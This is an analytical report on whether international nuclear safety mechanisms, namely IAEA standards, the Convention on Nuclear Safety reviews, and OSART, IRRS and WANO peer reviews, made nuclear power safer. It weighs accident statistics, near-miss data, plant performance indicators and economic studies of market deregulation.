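# Did nonbinding international nuclear safety mechanisms make nuclear power safer?

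## What the mechanisms are and what would count as success

The country where a nuclear power plant is located is responsible for its safety. That country's regulator licenses and inspects the reactor and can order it to shut down. No international body has any of these powers, but an accident can contaminate other countries. On 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed the core of a reactor at Chernobyl, in what was then Soviet Ukraine. It spread radioactive material over some 60,000 square miles, mostly in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, and smaller amounts reached the rest of Europe.

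Since the early 1980s, governments and plant operators have built international arrangements meant to raise safety without taking control away from individual states. They rely on published standards, mutual questioning and visits by foreign experts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, runs or hosts most of them, and the nuclear industry runs the rest.

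### The mechanisms

The IAEA's founding statute authorizes it to set safety standards, which it publishes in three tiers. The Safety Fundamentals contain the basic objective and principles, the Safety Requirements list what a state or operator must have in place to meet them, and the Safety Guides recommend ways of doing so. Committees of experts from member states draft the texts. According to IAEA training material, the agency's Board of Governors then approves the Requirements, and the Director General approves the Guides. National regulators are among the main users of the standards, and they decide whether and how to use them. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation says in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* that it used them as a benchmark when it revised its own assessment principles.

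The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that states negotiated after Chernobyl, came into force in October 1996. By April 2026 it had 98 parties, of which 37 had nuclear power plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut down. Its core is a review cycle of about three years, whose timetable the parties set out in the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023). About nineteen months before a review meeting, the parties divide into country groups that mix states with many reactors, few and none. Each party submits a national report, in effect a self-assessment, seven and a half months before the meeting. Other parties can post written questions until four months before the meeting, and answers are due one month before it. In Vienna each party presents its report to its group and takes further questions, and the group then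 agrees by consensus on a country review report. This may list "Challenges" (difficult issues, or weaknesses to put right), "Suggestions" (actions needed to carry out the treaty's duties better) and practices that deserve praise. At the next meeting the group checks what the party has done about the Challenges and Suggestions.

Parties submitted 5,481 written questions before the April 2026 meeting, and the groups identified 164 Challenges and 57 Suggestions (Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, *Summary Report*, 2026). Seventy-nine parties presented reports, so the average was roughly two Challenges and less than one Suggestion per country. Switzerland's regulator, ENSI (2026), reported that the country's single Challenge concerned the long-term availability of technical expertise. The debates are confidential, and the public summary does not show which country received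 which finding.

Peer review missions go into more detail, because the reviewers visit the host's offices and plants. In *Supporting Member States*, the IAEA lists 17 review and advisory services, all provided only at a state's request. One of these, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), examines the national regulator and the laws behind it. A government asks for a mission two to three years in advance, and the regulator then assesses itself against the standards, which usually takes more than nine months. A team of 12 to 21 experts, mostly senior regulators from other countries, reads the self-assessment, interviews officials and watches the regulator at work for 9 to 15 days. The team's report makes recommendations where the host falls short of the Safety Requirements and suggestions where it could improve further. These suggestions are weaker than a "Suggestion" under the Convention,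 which marks an action that is needed. The IAEA encourages hosts to publish the report and to invite a follow-up mission two to four years later. It counts 149 IRRS missions from 2006 to 2024.

The Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) looks at how operators run a plant. The IAEA created it in 1982, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, and the first team went to the Kori plant in South Korea the following year. According to the IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)*, a team of two or three agency staff and ten or more outside experts spends three weeks at the plant and more than half of its review time watching people work. A smaller team normally returns for a week about 18 months later. By May 2022 the agency had carried out 213 missions at 119 plants in 37 countries, and 156 follow-up visits. The advice is usually practical. For example, the team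 that visited Rooppur, Bangladesh's first nuclear power plant, in August 2025 encouraged the operator to improve fire prevention and the supervision of plant operations (IAEA 2025). OSART teams do not check compliance with national law or judge a plant's overall safety.

Operators also review one another. American companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and in 1989 the industry set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Every organisation that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to WANO. Both associations send teams of industry staff to members' plants. WANO also publishes performance figures, including the number of unplanned automatic scrams, or rapid reactor shutdowns.

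### What "nonbinding" means

The term "nonbinding" needs some care because one of these mechanisms, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, is a treaty. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) describes it as the key "legally binding instrument" for nuclear safety, which is correct in law. Each party must report, attend review meetings, maintain a system of licensing, inspection and enforcement, and keep its regulator effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear power.

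The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) lacks detail and force. It commits parties to general principles, and most of its safety articles require only "the appropriate steps". The closest it comes to a firm rule is that a party that cannot upgrade an unsafe old plant should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but the timing may take account of energy supply and of social and economic effects. Parties that disagree about what the treaty means are to consult one another at a meeting. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted in *Nuclear Safety* (2010) that the Convention neither provides sanctions nor requires any unsafe reactor to close. More than 13 years after the Convention came into force, Russia was still running 11 Chernobyl-type reactors, though Russian regulators told GAO that they had made adequate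 safety upgrades to all of them.

Even the treaty's basic duties, such as submitting a national report and attending meetings, are not enforced. Thirteen parties submitted no report for the 2026 meeting, and eleven did not attend. The parties' summary report named them and "highly encouraged" fuller participation. None of these states operates a nuclear power plant, so their absence probably did little harm to reactor safety, but the treaty provides no stronger remedy for states with many reactors.

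The standards and missions are even less binding. States must apply the standards only to operations that receive IAEA assistance, and no state has to invite a mission or follow its advice. But a government can make a standard binding on every operator in the country by copying it into national regulations. The European Union did something similar in 2009, when it adopted a nuclear safety directive based partly on IAEA documents and the Convention, and gave member states until June 2011 to write it into national law. So international mechanisms that are nonbinding on states can still lead to binding rules for plant operators.

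### From advice to lower risk

A review makes a reactor safer most directly through four steps: the reviewers give advice, the host accepts it, the host's rules or practice change, and the risk of an accident falls. GAO had early doubts about this sequence. In its 1999 testimony on the Convention, also titled *Nuclear Safety*, GAO found it "unclear how peer pressure will accomplish change".

A hypothetical example shows where the sequence can fail. A plant has two sets of cables for its emergency cooling pumps, in adjoining rooms, so that a fire in one room leaves the other set intact. A mission team notices that workers wedge open the fire door between the rooms and recommends keeping it shut.

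The plant manager may reply that the national regulator has never objected and do nothing more, in which case the team has given advice but the host has not accepted it. If the manager agrees and issues an instruction, but the night shift keeps wedging the door open because the room behind it is too hot to work in, acceptance has produced only a document. If the plant improves the ventilation and fits an alarm, and the door stays shut, practice has changed. Even then, if an unsealed cable duct runs through the same wall, a fire can spread as easily as before and the risk has not fallen.

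Even where every link holds, the gain may be too small to see. Suppose the plant's chance of a core damage accident, in which the fuel overheats and is badly damaged or melts, is 50 in a million per year, and fires spreading through this door account for 1 of those 50. Shutting the door would cut the risk by 2 percent. If 400 reactors corrected the same fault, the world would avoid 400 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0004 accidents a year, or one every 2,500 years. Twenty corrections of this size at every reactor would avoid one accident every 125 years. That improvement would be well worth having, but it could not be detected by counting accidents over a few decades.

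Some effects bypass the first link, so a count of recommendations carried out does not include them. A regulator that assesses itself ahead of a mission may correct faults before the foreign team arrives. Officials of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told GAO that writing a national report forces regulators and operators to think about even routine procedures, because their peers will read it. Reviewers also take ideas home to their own plants.

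### The counterfactual

To tell whether a review worked, we have to compare what the state or plant did afterwards with what it would have done without the review, since it might have made some improvements anyway. Suppose a mission makes 20 findings and the plant has dealt with 19 of them by the follow-up. If the plant had already scheduled 12 of those improvements, the mission can claim credit for the other 7, plus any time it saved on the 12.

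Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so analysts have to estimate it. One way is to compare a state with its own past, but this risks confounding, which means mixing a mechanism's effect with that of something else that changed at the same time. For example, while countries with Soviet-designed reactors were joining the Convention and hosting missions, the United States and 20 other countries and international organisations contributed $1.9 billion to improve safety at such reactors. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia, all parties to the Convention, later closed eight reactors of designs that safety experts considered inherently unsafe. GAO reported that the European Union had made these closures a condition of membership, and EU officials said that nobody had ever intended the Convention as a means of closing reactors. An analyst who only compared the periods before and after these states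 joined the Convention would wrongly attribute the closures to it.

The other way is to compare states or plants that took part with those that did not. This runs into selection effects, which are misleading results that arise because the two groups differed to begin with. Suppose missions have no effect. Five well-run plants, averaging one scram a year each, invite missions because they expect to do well, while five badly run plants, averaging three, invite none. The reviewed plants would still have a third as many scrams as the others.

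The bias can also run the other way: if plants that raise safety concerns attract more reviewers, reviewed plants may look worse than the rest even where the reviews helped. By 2022 Ukraine had hosted 14 missions under the OSART programme, more than any country except France, and these included special expert missions to Soviet-type reactors.

### What each kind of evidence can reach

The Convention's stated objectives include preventing accidents with radiological consequences, so its own standard of success is at the end of the chain. Its parties have never agreed on how to measure success. Half of the parties that answered a GAO survey in 2009–10 said that the lack of performance metrics limited the treaty's usefulness, and GAO advised the US government to press for metrics in national reports. GAO later recorded that the United States made a proposal in 2011 and another country made a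 similar one in 2012, but neither gained consensus, and the 2014 review meeting did not discuss the matter. Anyone judging the mechanisms has to rely on evidence that covers only parts of the chain.

| Evidence | Links it can reach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accident counts | Risk, directly | What caused any change; gains too small to show in so few accidents |
| Plant indicators such as scrams | Changed practice, and risk at one remove | Who or what deserves the credit; rare chains of failures |
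| Follow-up missions | Acceptance, and changed rules or practice | Whether risk fell; whether the host would have acted anyway |
| Surveys of officials | Advice and acceptance, as participants see them | Whether practice matches the perception |
| Traced cases | Every link up to changed practice, and sometimes the counterfactual | How much risk fell; whether the case is typical |

Defenders of the missions are most likely to cite the follow-up results. In *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*, World Nuclear News reported that plants had resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, over 95 percent of the issues that 35 follow-up missions checked between 2012 and 2018. This is good evidence that hosts take the advice seriously, but by this measure the invented plant with the shut fire door and the unsealed duct would also count as a success.

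Surveys are easier to overinterpret. Nearly all the parties that answered GAO called the Convention very or somewhat useful for safety, and together they operated 404 of the world's 437 reactors. But only 32 of the 64 parties completed the survey. GAO compared them with the other half by region, number of plants, length of membership and similar traits, and found the two groups well balanced. This comparison doesn't show whether parties with a low opinion of the Convention were less likely to reply. The respondents were also rating a process they took part in.

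Traced cases take more work to establish. Representatives of China and Pakistan told GAO that the Convention had helped make their regulators more independent. An investigator testing such a claim would check when other parties raised the issue, when the government began drafting the new law, and whether the drafters' papers mention the review. If the drafting came first, the claim is weak even if officials later credited the Convention.

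## Why counts of severe accidents cannot give the answer

Counting accidents is easier than tracing cases. If the mechanisms made nuclear power safer, the number of severe accidents per reactor-year, the unit analysts use for one reactor operating for one year, should have fallen.

### Before and after Chernobyl

No official list of accidents exists for this test, so Ha-Duong and Journé (2014) had to compile one from published literature for *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*. States report significant events to the IAEA, but the reports stay public for only 12 months, according to *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018).

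Three core damage accidents at commercial plants are undisputed: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami. Rose and Sweeting used Wikipedia's lists of reactors to calculate that the world's reactors had accumulated 14,766 reactor-years of operation by the end of 2011. They put the world fleet at about 420 reactors in the mid-1980s and 450 in 2011, which implies that roughly 3,600 to 4,000 of those reactor-years came before Chernobyl. The German nuclear safety organisation GRS counts 415 reactors operating now. Adding 14 years for a fleet of between 415 and 450 brings the total to about 20,800 reactor-years at the end of 2025, of which about 17,000 came after Chernobyl.

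On these figures, the world had one accident per 1,900 reactor-years up to and including Chernobyl, and one per 17,000 since. With only three accidents in total, chance could have produced this ninefold drop in the observed rate.

If the accident rate never changed, each accident's probability of falling in the earlier period equals that period's share of all reactor-years. With round figures of 4,000 reactor-years before and 16,000 after, that share is 0.2. The chance that at least two of three accidents fall in the earlier period is then 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or about 10 percent. If we count damaged reactors instead of sites, two fall in the earlier period and three in the later one. The chance of at least two out of five falling in the earlier period is 1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.263, or about 26 percent. With the sourced reactor-year figures instead of the round ones, the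 chances are 8 to 10 percent for sites and 21 to 25 percent for reactors. Statisticians usually want a figure below 5 percent before they rule out chance.

The same data cannot rule out a rise in the accident rate either. With accidents counted by site, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a doubling of the rate to a fall by a factor of about 500.

### How many accidents a fair test would need

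Waiting for more data does not help much. Suppose the mechanisms halved the accident rate. That would be a large achievement, since the plant in the earlier example would have to correct 25 faults as serious as the open fire door to do the same. Suppose also that an analyst compares two periods with equal numbers of reactor-years, accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

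The analyst then needs a first period long enough to produce about 36 accidents. The second period would produce about 18. The standard deviation of the difference is √(36 + 18), or about 7.3, so the expected difference of 18 is about 2.5 standard deviations. A difference of 1.64 standard deviations clears the 5 percent threshold, and the expected difference must be a further 0.84 above that for the result to clear it four times out of five.

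At one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, the first period would need 180,000 reactor-years to reach 36 expected accidents, and the second period would need the same number of reactor-years. Today's fleet would take almost 870 years to accumulate the combined 360,000. Nuclear power's history so far amounts to about 6 percent of that total. Detecting even a tenfold fall in the rate would require about nine expected accidents in the first period, or 45,000 reactor-years.

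### Choices that change the result

With so few accidents, small decisions about what to count can reverse the conclusion. Rose and Sweeting include a fourth core melt, at Chapelcross in Scotland in 1967. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) lists ten accidents, including partial melts and accidents at small experimental reactors. The table shows the constant-rate calculation for each list, and then with the dividing date moved.

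| Accidents counted | Dividing date | Before | After | Chance of at least this many before, if the rate never changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima, by site | Just after Chernobyl | 2 | 1 | 8–10% |
| The same, by damaged reactor | Just after Chernobyl | 2 | 3 | 21–25% |
| Rose and Sweeting's four | Just after Chernobyl | 3 | 1 | About 2% |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's ten | Just after Chernobyl | 8 | 2 | Below 0.01% |
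| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima, by site | 1 January 1986 | 1 | 2 | 42–46% |
| The same, by site | October 1996, when the Convention came into force | 2 | 1 | 33–36% |

The list of ten is strong evidence that core melts became rarer. But seven of its eight earlier accidents happened before the first OSART mission in 1983, and five of those were in 1969 or earlier, when the industry was small and many designs were new. So the comparison mostly measures how much reactors improved on their early designs.

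The date dividing "before" from "after" is a problem because governments created the mechanisms in response to accidents. OSART followed Three Mile Island, and the Convention followed Chernobyl. A "before" period that ends with the accident that prompted the reform is bound to show a high accident rate. If accidents happen at a constant rate and the period is set to end with the second one, dividing two by the reactor-years overstates the true rate by a factor of two on average. Some improvement would therefore appear afterward even if the reform did nothing. Moving the dividing date back four months, to the start of 1986, puts Chernobyl in the "after" period and makes most of the apparent improvement disappear.

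Reactors on one site also don't fail independently, although the calculation assumes they do. One tsunami disabled three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, so counting three accidents treats a single unlucky event as three independent ones. The wave also flooded the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, where operators kept control through skilful accident management and because one of four external power lines survived (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*). If that line had failed too, the worldwide count of damaged reactors might have risen from five to as many as nine, without any difference in safety practices.

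### What the published estimates found

Statisticians have tried to make up for the small number of accidents by using longer lists or more elaborate models. For core melts alone, Rose and Sweeting divided their four accidents by 14,766 reactor-years and got a rate of about one per 3,700 reactor-years. The 95 percent interval runs from one per 1,442 to one per 13,548. In a world with 443 reactors, that range implies between 0.8 and 7.7 core melts in 25 years.

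Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted four models to their ten core melts. One that assumed a constant rate put the risk in 2010, just before Fukushima, at one core melt per 1,600 reactor-years, and including Fukushima raised that estimate by 8 percent. Another allowed a steady decline over time and put the 2010 risk at about one per 103,000, which more than tripled when Fukushima was included. Their preferred model gives recent accidents more weight than old ones. Its estimate rose from about one per 22,600 reactor-years to one per 510, a factor of about 44, though the paper's abstract describes the rise as tenfold.

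Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, used a wider definition of an accident and analysed 61 events between 1957 and 2011 that each cost more than $20 million. They found 3.6 such events per 1,000 reactor-years from 1970 onwards and 2.8 from 1988 onwards. Using a model with a steady decline, they estimated a fall of 1.4 percent a year, but with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, and the data after 1988 showed no decline. Differences in reporting may explain part of the pattern. Every Asian event in the data after 1988 came from India or Japan, and American reports became unusually frequent after Three Mile Island.

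*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports the result most favourable to the mechanisms. Using 174 events, it found that the rate of those costing over $20 million dropped significantly after Chernobyl, then stayed roughly level at two to three per 1,000 reactor-years. The Convention cannot have caused the drop, because it came into force ten years after Chernobyl, and OSART missions had started only three years before the accident. The events also include accidents at mines, at fuel factories and in transport, although the rate is calculated per reactor-year.

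They also found that the median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the largest losses grew. Fukushima alone accounts for about 60 percent of all the damage since 1946. Expected harm can therefore rise even as the number of accidents falls. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), they extended the list to 216 events and estimated a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

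Rose and Sweeting tested whether accidents became rarer as operators gained experience, and the result depended on which list of accidents they used. They found no learning effect in sixteen events from a list in the *Guardian* newspaper. In a longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, who also supplied the data for Hofert and Wüthrich, the yearly rate fell from 10 per 1,000 reactors in 1963 to 4 per 1,000 in 2010. This decline was fairly even, so it began about twenty years before the first OSART mission.

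### Calculated risk

Engineers can also estimate risk without waiting for accidents. They list the events that could start one, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power, and work out which combinations of further failures would damage the core. They add up the probabilities of these sequences to get the calculated core damage frequency. The model for Leibstadt, a Swiss plant, has more than 200 starting events and millions of sequences, according to Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues.

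This method can detect improvements far too small to show up in accident counts. If a model included the open fire door from the earlier example, it would show the 2 percent reduction in risk as soon as the door was kept shut. But if the modellers had overlooked the unsealed cable duct in the same wall, the model would show an improvement that had not happened. Such gaps are common. The US regulator's models failed to capture 30 percent of the significant near misses at American plants between 2000 and 2010.

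Calculated accident frequencies also tend to be much lower than historical ones. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) illustrates the gap for a fleet of 400 reactors, where past events imply a major accident every 25 years and calculations imply one every 2,500 years. *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Zio, 2024) puts the probability of core damage at two to two hundred times the values in recent licensing submissions. Part of the gap may be real progress, since the historical average includes old reactors and the calculations describe current ones. Some calculations also leave out earthquakes, floods and other external hazards, which is a serious omission if *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) is right that exogenous factors account for 95 percent of the risk.

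Comparisons between countries are harder still, because methods and quality vary widely. An analyst can compare one plant's calculated frequency before and after a change if the model stayed the same, but would still need other evidence that an international review prompted the change.

### Near misses

A precursor is an event that would have damaged the core if something else had also gone wrong. Analysts estimate the probability that each precursor would have led to core damage, add up these probabilities, and divide by the number of reactor-years. Suppose a fleet has ten precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, nine with a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The probabilities add up to 0.00109, with 92 percent of that coming from the one serious event. Dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives a rate of about 1.1 core damage accidents per million reactor-years.

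The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the best-documented precursor programme. It generally counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, with a higher threshold for some events that shut a reactor down. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began, with no significant trend within the decade. At that rate, the United States alone has 36 precursors in about five years, enough to detect a halving of their number. Total risk is harder to track than the number of precursors, because two of the 74 events account for about 65 percent of it.

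Precursors provide good evidence of a large improvement. The US regulator estimated a core damage frequency of about one per 430 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979. For the period since 1980, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues estimate about one per 17,000. They attribute the fall to the equipment changes and lessons that followed the regulator's action plan after Three Mile Island, which was a national programme with legal force.

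Data are much weaker for plants outside the United States, where the same researchers had to infer each event's probability from its rating on the IAEA's seven-level severity scale. They call the results very imprecise. They estimate about five core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years in Eastern Europe, even excluding Chernobyl, compared with about one in northern and western Europe and Canada. These are averages over the whole operating history, so they can't show whether Eastern European plants improved after international reviews began.

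A successful review mission could even make the figures look worse. If it persuades a plant to report faults that its staff used to hide, the number of recorded precursors will rise while the plant becomes safer.

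## What plant performance since the 1980s shows, and who can claim credit

Reactors produce far more data on routine performance than on near misses. Operators record how much electricity a plant generates, how often it shuts down unexpectedly and how much radiation its workers receive. WANO tracks about 60 such indicators, and by the end of 2025 its monitoring system covered more than 400 reactors, according to the news agency NucNet.

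The best-documented indicators have improved a great deal since the 1980s. We would expect this if the international mechanisms worked, but national rules, technology and electricity markets also changed over the same years.

### What the indicators measure

A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it generates as a share of what it would generate at full power all year. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) uses the IAEA's reactor database to calculate a world average of 62.3 percent in the 1970s and 81.7 percent for 2009 to 2018, excluding Japan from the later period. The average reached 83.7 percent in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025*.

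Two related measures better reflect how well staff run a plant. The energy availability factor also counts electricity that the plant could have supplied but the grid did not need. The unplanned capability loss factor counts only output lost to equipment failures and other problems within management's control. A reactor that loses ten days of full output in a year to a broken pump has an unplanned loss of 10/365, or 2.7 percent.

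High availability is weak evidence of safety. A plant can raise it for a while by postponing maintenance, and a strict regulator can lower it. Ten American reactors were out of service for a year or more between 1996 and 1998, a period when US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors found dozens of problems at several plants. After Fukushima, the IAEA recorded zero availability for Japanese reactors that were waiting for permission to restart.

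Scrams are more directly connected with safety. The usual indicator is the number of unplanned automatic scrams per 7,000 hours of reactor operation (about 80 percent of a year). Davis and Wolfram's 2011 draft of *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* counts 831 scrams at 103 American reactors from 1999 to 2009. That is 0.73 per reactor-year, or about 0.64 per 7,000 hours of operation. The rate fell fairly steadily over the period.

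A scram means the protection system worked, but it also strains equipment and leaves the cooling systems to remove the remaining heat. If accidents starting with an ordinary scram made up a tenth of a plant's core damage risk, halving the number of scrams would cut the total risk by 5 percent and leave the risk from floods and earthquakes unchanged. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi had all scrammed correctly when the earthquake struck.

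Operators can also improve the score by shutting a reactor down by hand just before the automatic system would act. Averages can hide weak plants too. A median, for example, can improve while the worst plants stay as bad as they were. In a set of industry figures on World Construction Network, every indicator is a median except the scram rate, which is a mean across plants.

Collective radiation dose is the sum of the doses that everyone working at a plant receives. It has fallen steadily worldwide since the early 1990s, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Thirtieth Annual Report of the ISOE Programme, 2020* (2023). In the United States, the NRC recorded an average of 710 person-millisieverts per light-water reactor in 2015, equivalent to 710 people receiving one millisievert each. By 2024 the average had fallen by a quarter, to 530. Dose is a good measure of how well a plant protects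 its workers, but it has little to do with severe accidents. A manager could even reduce it by skipping inspections in radioactive areas.

Safety system performance, the indicator closest to accident risk, measures how much of the time emergency equipment, such as cooling pumps and diesel generators, is unavailable. But it treats each system separately. The invented plant with the open fire door could receive a perfect score if both sets of pumps were ready all year, even though a single fire could disable both.

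Counts of safety events have the same weakness as counts of precursors, because both depend on reporting. Bizet (2017) studied significant safety events at French nuclear plants and found that closer local monitoring made managers follow the reporting rules better but did not change how much care they took over safety.

### Six explanations for the improvement

Improvement at existing reactors clearly accounts for a large part of the rise in the world capacity factor. The simplest explanation would be that weak plants closed. If one reactor has an availability of 90 percent and another 60, closing the second raises the average from 75 to 90, even though neither has improved. Benson tested this by following 592 reactors over time. Availability at the same reactor rose by 0.285 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 0.045, and the estimate was almost identical when he compared reactors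 within countries. Over 38 years, roughly the time from the mid-1970s to the middle of his later period, the yearly gain adds up to 11 points. The world capacity factor rose by 19 points over the same interval, though the two measures differ slightly.

Much of that improvement came from operators learning how to run their plants. They fixed faults in the original construction, trained their staff and improved maintenance. They also refuelled faster. Benson cites US government figures showing that the average refuelling outage fell from a peak of 80 days in 1997 to 33 days in 2017. For a reactor that refuels every 18 months, this adds almost nine percentage points of availability. Shorter outages are a commercial achievement and provide little evidence about accident risk.

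Learning overlaps with the international explanations, since reviews are one way for operators to learn from one another. For example, the NEA attributes the decline in worker dose to regulation, new technology, plant modifications, better water chemistry, management support and the worldwide exchange of experience. Operators exchange some of that experience through a voluntary information system that the NEA and the IAEA have sponsored since 1992. It covered 345 operating reactors at the end of 2021, according to the NEA's *Occupational Exposures at Nuclear Power Plants (2021)*. The timing of the decline is consistent with the system having helped, but the NEA is assessing its own programme and does not estimate how much each cause contributed.

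There is also a strong case for crediting national rules, particularly in the United States. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) compared unplanned outages before Three Mile Island, during the response to it, and in a later period that ended more than 12 years after the accident. It found that scrams became less frequent after the accident and the NRC's efforts to improve safety. But the industry founded INPO in the same year as the accident, so a comparison over time cannot separate the regulator's effect from that of the industry's own reviews. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) compared plants with one another instead, and found that American reactors with longer reviews of their operating licences later had fewer reportable safety events. The longer reviews may have caught more faults, or those reactors may have differed in other ways.

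Industry peer pressure and the IAEA's standards and missions are harder to assess because they reach almost every country. Whatever they contributed, large differences remain. Benson's averages for 2009 to 2018 include these:

| Country | Energy availability | Unplanned loss |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 90.8% | 1.9% |
| China | 89.0% | 0.9% |
| World, excluding Japan | 82.9% | 4.6% |
| Russia | 81.0% | 2.7% |
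| South Korea | 80.8% | 1.5% |
| France | 75.4% | 8.9% |
| United Kingdom | 74.6% | 13.3% |

France, the most frequent host of OSART missions, had unplanned losses almost twice the world average. This does not prove that the missions failed, because French plants might have done worse without them. And Britain's reactors are mainly gas-cooled, a type few other countries built. But a country's use of international reviews is a poor guide to how reliably its plants run.

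### What electricity market reform changed

Economists have tested electricity market reform more carefully than any other explanation. Until the late 1990s, regulated American utilities could recover their costs from customers almost regardless of how well their reactors ran. Many states then opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers. The new owners earned the market price for what they generated, so every idle day cost them money. At a typical price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a plant with two large reactors produced about $120,000 worth of electricity an hour.

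The other reactors stayed with their utilities, so researchers could use them as a comparison group, in a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the sold reactors ran at 80 percent of capacity before the sales and 94 percent afterwards, while the others went from 85 to 89 percent. The sold reactors improved by 14 percentage points and the others by 4, so the estimated effect of selling is 10 points. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have improved equally without any sales.

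Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and consolidation went with a 10 percent improvement in operating performance, mainly through shorter outages. The 2011 draft gives the details. It uses monthly data for 1970 to 2009, more than 36,000 observations, and a model that we can write as:

output = β × sold + age + reactor effect + month effect + error

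"Sold" is 0 before a reactor's sale and 1 afterwards, so β is the effect of the sale. The reactor effect removes lasting differences between reactors, such as design. The month effect removes changes that affected every reactor at once, such as a new national rule. Adding reactor effects raised the estimate from 6.5 to 10.4 percentage points, because the reactors that changed hands had performed worse than the others for years.

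Selection is less of a worry here than for voluntary reviews. State policy almost always decided whether reactors were sold, so buyers did not simply pick the ones with the most room to improve. The estimate barely changed when Davis and Wolfram left out the Northeast, which had more than half of the sold reactors. It fell somewhat but remained large when they removed the long outages of 1996 to 1998. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, repeated the analysis with more years of data and got a similar result.

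The sales also brought more reactors under the same operators. Each additional reactor an operator ran was associated with an improvement of about half a percentage point at its other reactors, but this estimate was not statistically significant in the main comparison. Davis and Wolfram concluded that consolidation explained very little of the overall gain.

Reactor sales can explain only a small part of the long-term American improvement. Output as a share of design capacity rose from 61 percent in the 1970s to 92 percent in the 2000s, a gain of 31 points. Even if 48 of 103 reactors each gained 10 points from their sale, the fleet average would have risen by about 5 points, roughly a sixth of the total gain.

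The evidence on safety is weaker. The draft's best estimate is that selling a reactor reduced its scrams by 30 percent, but the p-value was 0.09, too high to rule out chance. The data ruled out an increase of more than about 5 percent. Scrams fell at both sold and unsold reactors, with little sign of divergence. Most of the decline must therefore have come from something both groups shared, such as federal regulation, INPO, better equipment or general learning.

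Hausman (2014) applied the same method to several safety measures in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* and found that safety improved after the sales. In her summary, she reports fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, lower radiation exposure for workers, and fewer "initiating events", unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction. She calls the individual estimates noisy because such events are rare. She also thinks the result depends on a strong regulator, since owners have reason to prevent safety problems when they know the regulator can close an unsafe plant.

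Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the initiating events. After correcting what they regarded as errors in data and method, they found much smaller and less significant effects. Leaving out just 2008 and 2009 made the effect statistically insignificant. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The safest conclusion is that competition did not visibly harm safety, and that the claim that it improved safety is unsettled.

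Benson extended the analysis to the rest of the world, using almost 180,000 monthly observations of 552 reactors. In the United States and Canada, privately owned reactors gained about 7 points of availability after their owners separated them from the regulated grid business. Government-owned reactors gained 11 points when the separation was combined with a competitive market. In the worldwide sample, the same combination had no measurable effect on government-owned reactors. These results are preliminary, and an unfinished check for selection bias suggested smaller effects, possibly none. Market reform therefore probably does not explain the improvement outside North America.

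### Why the method rarely works for international mechanisms

Difference-in-differences requires some reactors that a change affected and some that it did not. Most countries with nuclear plants joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety within a few years of one another, and every nuclear operator now belongs to WANO. If all reactors come under a mechanism in the same month, the "joined" variable that replaces "sold" in the equation switches from 0 to 1 for all of them at once. The month effect already absorbs any change shared by all reactors, so researchers cannot separate the mechanism's effect from that of whatever else happened that month.

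Comparing a few countries that joined late with the rest would not solve the problem. An analyst would have to assume that the late joiners' reactors would otherwise have followed the same path as other countries' reactors, even though their governments had their own reasons for waiting. With only two or three such countries, a single fuel shortage or change of government could be mistaken for an effect of joining.

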